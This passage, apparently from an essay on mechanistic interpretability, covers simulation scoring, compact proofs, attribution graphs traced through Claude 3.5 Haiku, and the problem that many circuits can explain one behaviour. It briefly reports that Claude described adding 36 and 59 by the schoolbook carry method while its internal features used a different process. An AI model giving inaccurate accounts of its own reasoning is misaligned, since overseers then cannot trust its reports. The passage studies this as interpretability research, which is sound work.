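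Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time on the task, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on its own set of prompts. The two figures may measure slightly different things, since a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still give some third word a higher probability than either. In any case, a circuit that explains why the model favours the right name on average doesn't by itself explain which sentences the model will get wrong.

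### Measuring understanding

So far, the evidence that someone understands a network has been a mix of successful interventions and plausible descriptions. Researchers have looked for measures that depend less on judgement.

One of these is simulation scoring, which Steven Bills and others at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to test descriptions of single neurons. One language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "words for vehicles". Another model is given only the description and some new text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations. Researchers can apply the same test to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

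A high simulation score shows very little about simulatability in Lipton's sense. A description can let the simulator predict perfectly when a neuron will respond without explaining how the network computes or uses that response. The simulator is also usually a language model, which may be able to use a description too long or too subtle for a person.

Compact proofs come closer to measuring whether someone understands a mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no neurons. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If 40 and 38 both appear, 40 therefore gets about twelve times as much attention as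 38.

The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The simplest way to prove this is to run each network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Such a proof gives a straightforward explanation for every input, but it requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once, which the researcher can do only if she knows something about the mechanism. If she knows that order hardly matters, for instance, she needn't check every order separately. Where she doesn't know what a component does, she must assume the worst possible behaviour, so a poor account of the mechanism leads to a weak guarantee.

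| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs every sequence) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism, including the growth of attention with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

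Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the mechanism. The accuracy of that knowledge also mattered. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, which is very nearly true. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted this assumption more closely, though the relationship was only moderate.

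The drop from 99.9 to 70.2 per cent comes from the simplifications in the proof, not from any fault in the networks. Each simplification ignores some small, apparently random part of the weights. The resulting errors mostly stay small in the real network, but the proof must allow for all of them adding up in the worst way. Without doing the full calculation, Gross and colleagues couldn't find a general reason why this doesn't happen, and they suspect that in many cases no short, readable reason exists. If so, a person could understand everything systematic about a network and still be unable to show, from that understanding alone, that it works as well as it does.

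*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge any causal-mechanistic explanation, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But this means simplicity for a computer, so a proof with two million calculations counts as short even though a person would need years to check it by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that people can usually describe something more briefly once they understand it, but that a zip file is also shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. Proof length is therefore better for comparing two accounts of the same network than for deciding whether a person can follow either.

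So far, compact proofs also work only for small networks. Yip and colleagues used the method to test their account of the rectangles, and others have extended it to more general mathematical operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores whether researchers could derive them from crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that can span several layers. It leaves constructing a formal proof to future work.

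Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, present algorithms to find circuits that provably agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs, not just on the examples someone tested. This would help with the worry that a circuit fails on slightly different inputs. It doesn't show that anyone knows what the circuit is doing, because a computer can verify that two calculations agree without anyone being able to explain either.

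### One behaviour and the whole model

The network that adds modulo 113 does nothing else, so explaining how it adds explains the whole model. GPT-2 small can continue any English text, and an explanation of how it chooses between Mary and John doesn't explain how it continues a recipe or closes a bracket.

A circuit is harder to isolate than a path through a decision tree. A doctor can follow one patient's path without reading the other branches, because they play no part in the prediction. A defender of circuit analysis could reply that Lipton's practical standard only concerns the calculation behind one prediction, and could reasonably hope that a circuit is the equivalent path through a network. But in GPT-2 small, every head and every layer of neurons runs on every sentence, so researchers have to show by experiment that the heads and layers outside the circuit make little difference.

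A reader can also find the right branch of a decision tree by following its tests, such as a check on blood pressure. The name circuit includes no test for whether it applies to a given sentence. The reader has to recognise the pattern herself, and she may not notice that one more mention of Mary puts the sentence outside the range that Wang and colleagues studied.

Collecting more circuits would help but might not be enough. Nobody has a complete list of the things a language model can do, and the same component can play different roles in different circuits. For example, induction heads help to predict C in the sequence A B C A B, but in the name circuit they indicate where the repeated name first appeared. Circuits found in one model may also not carry over to others. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a few heads that directly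 affected the answer, but some of these didn't attend to the names at all. Even if researchers explained every behaviour of one model, the result could resemble an enormous decision tree, in which a person can follow any single path but can't take in the whole.

Lipton defines simulatability at the level of the entire model, so someone who follows the name circuit hasn't simulated GPT-2 small. At most, she has simulated part of how it handles one type of sentence, with a computer filling in the steps between the heads. The addition network comes much closer to his standard, partly because it is small and partly because of the analysis. Before the analysis, a person would have needed months to work through one sum and would have learned almost nothing about the next.

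## Does a traced circuit describe the model or a stand-in for it?

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit through GPT-2 small's own attention heads. In some of the best-known work on larger models, researchers instead trace circuits through a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original. The direct result is a circuit in the replacement. An accurate account of the replacement can still be false of the original model, which gives critics a strong reason to call this work post-hoc.

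### An old dilemma for explanations

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation matching a black box exactly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere. Oh (2024) writes in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model. These claims are compatible, because an exact explanation can replace the model if people can read it but explains nothing if they can't.

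The first half is a reason to prefer simple models, but it doesn't show that circuit analysis fails to describe complicated ones. Someone who knows how Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers on a circle can do the same sums without the network, but the account is still true of most of what the network does.

The second half is more serious, because nobody has an exact and readable account of a large model. Oh cites proofs that finding a concise circuit is typically so hard computationally that no method can guarantee a faithful one, except in very restricted cases. But an incomplete circuit may still be right about the parts of the computation it includes, or it may include steps the model doesn't perform and mislead anyone who relies on them.

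Gao and colleagues extend Rudin's complaint to mechanistic tools, saying that post-hoc methods rely on "auxiliary approximations rather than the model's native computation". LIME depends on a local surrogate model, probes find correlations that the model may not use, and sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with some error. Gao and colleagues make only a partial exception for interventions. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced for Claude in 2025, combine a trained approximation with interventions, so they are a good test of how widely the complaint applies.

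### How researchers make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

They use a replacement because of the model's feed-forward layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with its attention layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a readable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own non-linear step. A circuit traced through all of them becomes too large to study. A transcoder avoids the neurons by predicting a layer's output directly from its input, using a small number of active features. The method of Ameisen and colleagues builds on this idea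 in six steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the feed-forward layers together. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If *a*₁ is the list of feature activations at the first layer, *a*₂ the list at the second, and so on, the estimated output of layer *n* is

 *ŷ*ₙ = *W*₁*a*₁ + *W*₂*a*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*a*ₙ,

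 where each *W* is a table of weights for writing to layer *n*. Training reduces the difference between the estimated and real outputs, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Claude has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward layers and keep the original attention layers. The result is the replacement model.
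3. They correct the replacement for one particular prompt. At each layer they add an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text takes from the others, at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others. Since the attention patterns are fixed, as are the factors that rescale activations, these direct effects are linear. A feature with activation *a*, connected to a later feature by a combined weight *w*, contributes *a* × *w* to it. The graph contains the features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the error terms.
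5. They prune the graph, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

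Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses about Claude, which only the last step can support. The exact match in the third step is not evidence for them, because the error terms guarantee it.

A version of the small network for 3*a* − 2*b* shows why. Suppose that its hidden units replace negative totals with zero, and that a stand-in estimates the output as 3*a* − 2.2*b*. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the network gives 10 and the stand-in gives 9.8, so the error term is 0.2. The table shows what happens if someone keeps this error term fixed and changes *b*:

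| Value of *b* (with *a* = 4) | Network | Stand-in plus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

The stand-in stays close to the model after a small change but not after a large one, because a hidden unit has switched off. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a curve closely near one point but less well farther away.

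### How well the replacement matches

Without the error terms, the match is much weaker. Ameisen and colleagues built replacements for an 18-layer research model smaller than Claude, and the largest chose the same next token as the original for about 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence, so very easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. The test is also strict, since one mistake anywhere in the replacement can spoil the output. The transcoder's normalised error, measured layer by layer, was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Claude.

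The error terms in a graph show how much the features fail to capture. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error terms, which no one can interpret. Sometimes the features capture very little. When the researchers gave Claude a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace how the refusal had begun.

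Anyone who reads the graph can see roughly how much these gaps leave out, but a wrong step is harder to notice. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misdescribes the order of the steps.

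The best general check is to make the same change in the original model and its replacement and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. But the differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects matched poorly. Larger transcoders imitate the original's outputs better, yet they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and clearly worse at predicting their size, so matching the model's behaviour more closely did not make the replacement's mechanism more like the original's.

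Predictions about individual features were more successful. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly one influenced the other in the graph, and compared this with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The correlation between the rankings was 0.72. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but need substantial improvement.

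The method also takes a lot of work and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. The hand-drawn diagrams leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

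### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap is attention. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model found the word by looking for what followed "Aunt" last time. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, because researchers had already explained the process in small models by discovering induction heads.

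The problem is worse when no one knows the mechanism in advance. In another example, Claude has to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from three labelled options. The graph shows that Claude answers B because a feature for text following the label "(b)" is active on the correct answer. It doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct, which is the interesting question. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only conjecture how these features affect attention.

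Error terms don't reveal this gap, because they measure what the transcoder gets wrong about the feed-forward layers, while the attention patterns are taken from the original model. A graph could therefore have no errors and still omit the most important step. The interventions don't reveal the gap either, because the researchers keep attention patterns fixed during those as well. They observe how the original model responds to a change when its attention patterns can't adjust.

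The graphs also show only active features, which can mislead people when a feature's absence matters. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for known people and facts suppress features that represent being unable to answer. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". To explain why Claude invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "unable to answer" features were inactive, but a standard graph won't include them.

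Other groups can now look for such failures. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) try to avoid this problem by decomposing the model's own weights instead of training an imitation of the model. Both methods still involve some approximation, because researchers have to decide which pieces matter for a given input.

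### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the most detailed example, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the features that led to its correct answer, 95.

To learn what each feature did, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A diagonal stripe meant the feature responded to a particular total, and a regular pattern of dots meant it responded to particular last digits. For these sums, the plots describe each feature completely. The researchers had earlier tried to label the features from examples of ordinary text and made numerous mistakes. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that responded to any total ending in 5.

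The graph shows several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to numbers of roughly the right size, then to the combination of something near 36 and something near 60, and finally to totals near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates features for totals ending in 5. A third path has a precision between these two. Claude then combines the results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without any step that carries a 1.

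The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why Claude needs some step of this kind. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect the total 5 directly from the two numbers. It would add a contribution *u* from the first number to a contribution *v* from the second, and become active if the result was positive. But

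[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)],

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have the wrong totals. The neurons in the original model also add up their inputs before applying a non-linear step, so they face the same restriction. This doesn't prove that Claude uses the particular table in the graph, but it does show that an intermediate step isn't just a product of the replacement.

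The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. The researchers reversed the activity of the features for a final 6 in the original model, which suppressed the last-digit path but left the estimate of the total mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, with the last digit it would get by adding 9 to itself. But when they reversed the features for a final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the neat result for 98 deserves some caution.

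Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude for the same sum in an ordinary conversation, and asked how it got the answer. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They made a graph for this answer and found the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data and learned to add through a different process.

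Claude's explanation closely resembles what Lipton called a text explanation, like the second model's account of the first one's game strategy. Claude produces both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation still follows the method people learn at school. A reader who checked only whether that method gives 95 would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

The answer 98 fits both accounts, since the schoolbook method also gives 98 if someone replaces the 6 with a 9 and adds 39 to 59. A better test is to remove the pair of digits. When the researchers did this by reversing the features for adding 6 and 9, Claude's answers spread over a range of about 5. A person who used the schoolbook method and lost the result of the ones column would know only that the answer lay between 80 and 98. Claude evidently kept a narrower estimate of the total, as the graph suggests.

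Two further findings make it less likely that the replacement invented these features. Yaniv Nikankin and others had studied the neurons of language models without a transcoder and found a similar collection of rules of thumb for size and last digits. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 in texts that don't look like sums. One was a list of academic references, in which Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

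### More than a local surrogate?

An attribution graph resembles LIME's linear formula for a single prediction, because both depend on a fitted stand-in, treat effects as linear and hold for only one input. Madsen and colleagues describe post-hoc explanation as using a separate algorithm, or sometimes an auxiliary model, to explain a black box, and a cross-layer transcoder is an auxiliary model.

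But LIME's formula only has to match the model's final outputs. Applied to 36 + 59, it could report that all four digits mattered, which is true of both the schoolbook method and the parallel paths. The transcoder, by contrast, has to match the output of every feed-forward layer, which leaves it less freedom to reach the right answer by a different method from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this helps but concede that it guarantees nothing. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, whose outputs would differ from the layers' on unusual inputs.

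An attribution graph also includes hypothesized intermediate steps, which researchers can test in the original model. For example, Claude correctly answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The graph shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated the California features they had found using a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". LIME could have shown that the word "Dallas" was important, but it can't represent Texas, which doesn't appear in the prompt.

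Researchers used the replacement model to choose this experiment, but they ran it on Claude itself. The result therefore shows that changing those activations changes which state's capital Claude names, regardless of the transcoder's errors. Gao and colleagues are right that the graph is an approximation, but their objection is much weaker against a specific claim that has passed such a test.

Some tests are less independent. Lindsey and colleagues hold some layers at altered values during an intervention, so the direct effects on other features within those layers will match the graph whatever the original model would normally do. They acknowledge this and regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit them.

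Other choices also make the tests easier to pass. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and try several layers before using the one with the largest effect. They also push some features far outside their normal range. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" when the prompt asked for its opposite, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. A graph contains thousands of precise predictions about how features affect each other, and these tests confirm only a few broad ones.

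### Can an approximation be good enough?

Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate but still defends them. Scientists often learn from models they know to be partly false, because they also know roughly where the simplifications are. Oh argues that an explanation can likewise provide understanding if people state its limits, derive predictions from it and test them. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within openly acknowledged limits.

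Oh also applies the objection to Rudin's own position. Even a model designed to be readable only approximates the world. Oh argues that if people accept such a model because it is understandable and reasonably accurate, they should be willing to accept an approximate explanation of a black box for the same reasons. The comparison is fair as far as usefulness goes. But someone relying on an inaccurate explanation may be wrong about the model as well as the world, while someone using a readable model knows how it reached its answer.

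Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and others. They trained a model on images of pancreas tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images it relied on. The results suggested that fat cells might matter, so the team measured how far these cells were from the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The distances were significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The team could check this finding without knowing exactly how the model worked. Madsen and colleagues similarly suggest that post-hoc explanations suit problems like drug discovery, where physical experiments can verify the hypotheses.

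This defence helps circuit research less than it might seem to. It covers models that scientists train to make predictions about nature, and Oh explicitly excludes generative models such as Claude. More importantly, Oh distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding a model, and says that the first may need less factual accuracy than the second. Klein and colleagues wanted to learn about diabetes, whereas circuit researchers want to learn about the model itself. An explanation that misdescribes the model's mechanism therefore fails at its main purpose, even if it leads to a useful discovery about something else.

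But circuit researchers can do what Oh asks by changing the original model's activations, which is their counterpart to measuring tissue. Oh notes that such direct access to internal states is an advantage AI systems have over human experts. Error terms also make some of the limits explicit, which LIME's formula doesn't do for a model's intermediate steps.

Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, and it is unclear how many tests a graph must pass. There may already be enough evidence that Claude usually doesn't need to carry the 1 when it adds. There is much less evidence to rule out a hidden reason for refusing a request, because the missing step could lie in the attention patterns, where neither the graph nor the interventions would reveal it.

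## What if several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Even if researchers trace a circuit through a model's own weights and it passes every test they try, someone else may find a different circuit that passes the same tests. Lipton's question "how does the model work?" seems to presuppose a single answer. If several conflicting answers do equally well, a researcher who publishes one has chosen it over the others, and the result starts to look like the plausible stories that Lipton called post-hoc explanations.

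### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is one correct explanation. They say a trained network contains an implicit explanation, which they call its "ur-explanation". This is an idealised explanation of the network's behaviour on some set of inputs, in terms of the structures it learned in training. In their view, researchers' explanations are right to the extent that they match it.

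An account is behaviourally faithful if it matches the model's outputs. For example, the schoolbook method of addition matches Claude's answers but not its internal steps. An explanatorily faithful account must also have intermediate states that match the model's activations at each layer.

To show that ur-explanations exist, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific realism:

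1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things that no one had observed when the theories were written.
2. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. An ordinary reason for the success is more believable than a miracle.
4. So the best theories are roughly true, and the things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

They use the argument twice, first with a neural network in place of the theory. Networks do very well on new data in tasks from recognising images to playing Go, and this would be miraculous if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. So there is an explanation to find inside the network.

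The second time, a researcher's account of the network takes the place of the theory. Suppose that the account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and that the activations represent the properties the researcher attributes to them. (Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it.) It would then be a miracle if the account were far from the ur-explanation.

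The first use is fairly convincing. A network that can add pairs of numbers it has never seen together must contain something that tracks addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the argument doesn't cover every case, because networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

The second use is weaker because its strength depends on how many wrong accounts there are. Suppose one account in a thousand is right, and a wrong account has a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests. About 50 wrong accounts will then pass along with the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that an earlier formal version of Putnam's argument neglected base rates, and they refer readers to a later version that avoids the mistake. But whether the argument works for circuits depends on how many wrong circuits pass, which they don't estimate.

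They also claim, in a single sentence, that the ur-explanation is unique, but none of the premises supports this. A theory's success can't show that it has no equally successful rival. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give an example from physics in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

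A network with fixed weights does exactly one calculation for each input, but there may be several good ur-explanations of that calculation. Unlike a trace, an ur-explanation has to leave out detail and pick out the structures that matter.

### Two circuits for exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two small networks that compute it. The counting circuit is

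*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*), *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

Its first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. Its second unit becomes active only if both are on, and the output then subtracts 2. The difference circuit is

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*), *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Here one unit detects *a* without *b*, the other detects *b* without *a*, and the output adds them up. The two circuits give the same output for all four inputs, so no one could tell them apart by their outputs alone. The table shows what happens when a researcher deletes *h*₂.

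| *a*, *b* | Output of either circuit | Counting circuit without *h*₂ | Difference circuit without *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The deletion distinguishes the circuits only for the inputs in the last two rows. A layer-by-layer comparison would also distinguish them, because when both inputs are 1, the hidden units hold 2 and 1 in the counting circuit but 0 and 0 in the difference circuit. An unusual input would work too. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the counting circuit gives 1 and the difference circuit gives 0.

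Suppose that a larger network contains both circuits and averages their outputs, and that people read anything above 0.25 as a yes. Either circuit alone would contribute 0.5 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, which is enough to get every answer right. A researcher who ran only the counting circuit and saw no mistakes might conclude that she had found the mechanism, and a colleague could conclude the same about the difference circuit. Each would have found part of it. Deleting either circuit leaves every answer unchanged but halves the output for a yes, from 1 to 0.5, which shows that the network was using both.

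Explanations can also disagree about what a single unit means. In the counting circuit, *h*₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, but someone might describe it more simply as detecting that at least one input is on. To test this, a researcher could run the circuit on 0 and 1 but replace *h*₁ with its value from the run on 1 and 1. At least one input is on in both cases, so under the simpler description, nothing should change. The output rises from 1 to 2, so this prediction is wrong about the number, although the answer is still yes. If only the answers matter, the simpler description passes every swap of this kind. The choice between the two descriptions therefore depends on how exact a match the researcher wants.

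### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, also computes exclusive-or. They looked for explanations in two ways, each matching a common strategy in circuit research.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network that connects inputs to output on its own, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by dividing its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The division had to be consistent with the meanings already given to the neurons that feed into that neuron. There is often more than one way to do this. For example, a neuron with three levels of activity has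 two possible dividing lines. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total across the 85 circuits.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. A network of this depth could build exclusive-or from simpler gates in 56 ways, and the team tried two of them. For each one, they searched for groups of neurons that could act as the intermediate gates. They tested these groups by swapping in activations from other inputs and checking whether the network always responded as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

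When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

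Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network trained on more tasks should have less spare capacity. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These figures aren't equally strong evidence. The 85 circuits only had to reproduce the network's behaviour when each was run alone. In the network that averages the counting circuit and the difference circuit, both would pass this test, although neither is the whole mechanism. Two circuits would also be counted separately if the only difference between them was a harmless extra connection. So finding 85 circuits doesn't mean that the network could be working in any of 85 unrelated ways.

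The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test. There may be so many partly because Méloux and colleagues allowed only 0 and 1 as intermediate values. Those two values can't describe a neuron that counts its inputs, so one more exact account of the neuron may appear as several different gates. But circuit researchers run the same risk when they describe continuous activations in simple words such as "detects a repeated name".

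The networks are tiny compared with a language model and perform only very simple tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they say that anyone who believes it disappears has to show why. Bushnaq and colleagues found noticeably different parts when they repeated their decomposition of the same language model, which is one reason for concern.

### How to match an algorithm to almost any network

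A layer-by-layer comparison requires a judgement about how to match the account to the model's numbers. An account of the name circuit might say that John's name appears twice. The model holds hundreds of numbers at each position in the text, and someone has to decide which combination of them represents this fact. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the result depends on that decision.

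In the method they examined, the translation is called an alignment map. It rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables without losing any information, and assigns some of these variables to each step of the algorithm. The researcher then performs a swap, which is activation patching on the new variables. She replaces the variables for one step with their values from another input, converts all the variables back into activations and runs the rest of the network.

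The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A computer program usually finds the map by adjusting it until the score is as high as possible.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of neurons. This reflects the common assumption that networks represent features as directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, they could match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves it, provided that four further conditions hold:

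- The possible inputs form a list that someone could number, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, though they admit that some of them can fail.

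The result is possible because a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer still identifies the input, the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, then set the activations so that the network produces that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

Their experiments went further than the proof, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to choose between two names, and the algorithm had one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. They tried to match this algorithm to models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, untrained models of every size, with random weights, scored 100 per cent. These models can't choose the right name, so a perfect score doesn't show how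 a model does the task.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before this point. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end.

Sutter and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. When they used linear maps, the intermediate steps seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two, but this difference disappeared when they used more flexible, non-linear maps.

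### Stricter tests

One remedy is to keep the maps linear. The Pythia results support this, since the linear score tracked what the model could do. But other researchers have strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those concepts. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case but say they can't give a formal reason. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task on its own. They advise deciding case by case.

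A better safeguard may be to test the map on data it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A map that captured how the model represents the order of names should have worked for any names.

Researchers can avoid the problem by intervening on parts that the network already has. Deleting *h*₂ in the exclusive-or example or deleting an attention head requires no alignment map. The drawback is that single neurons and heads often have no clear meaning.

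Tests of circuits have also become more formal. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and others set out three ideals: a circuit should perform about as well as the original model on the task, include all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. They developed statistical tests for each ideal, and more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. For example, a researcher might test whether she can reject the hypothesis that her circuit is less faithful than 90 per cent of random circuits.

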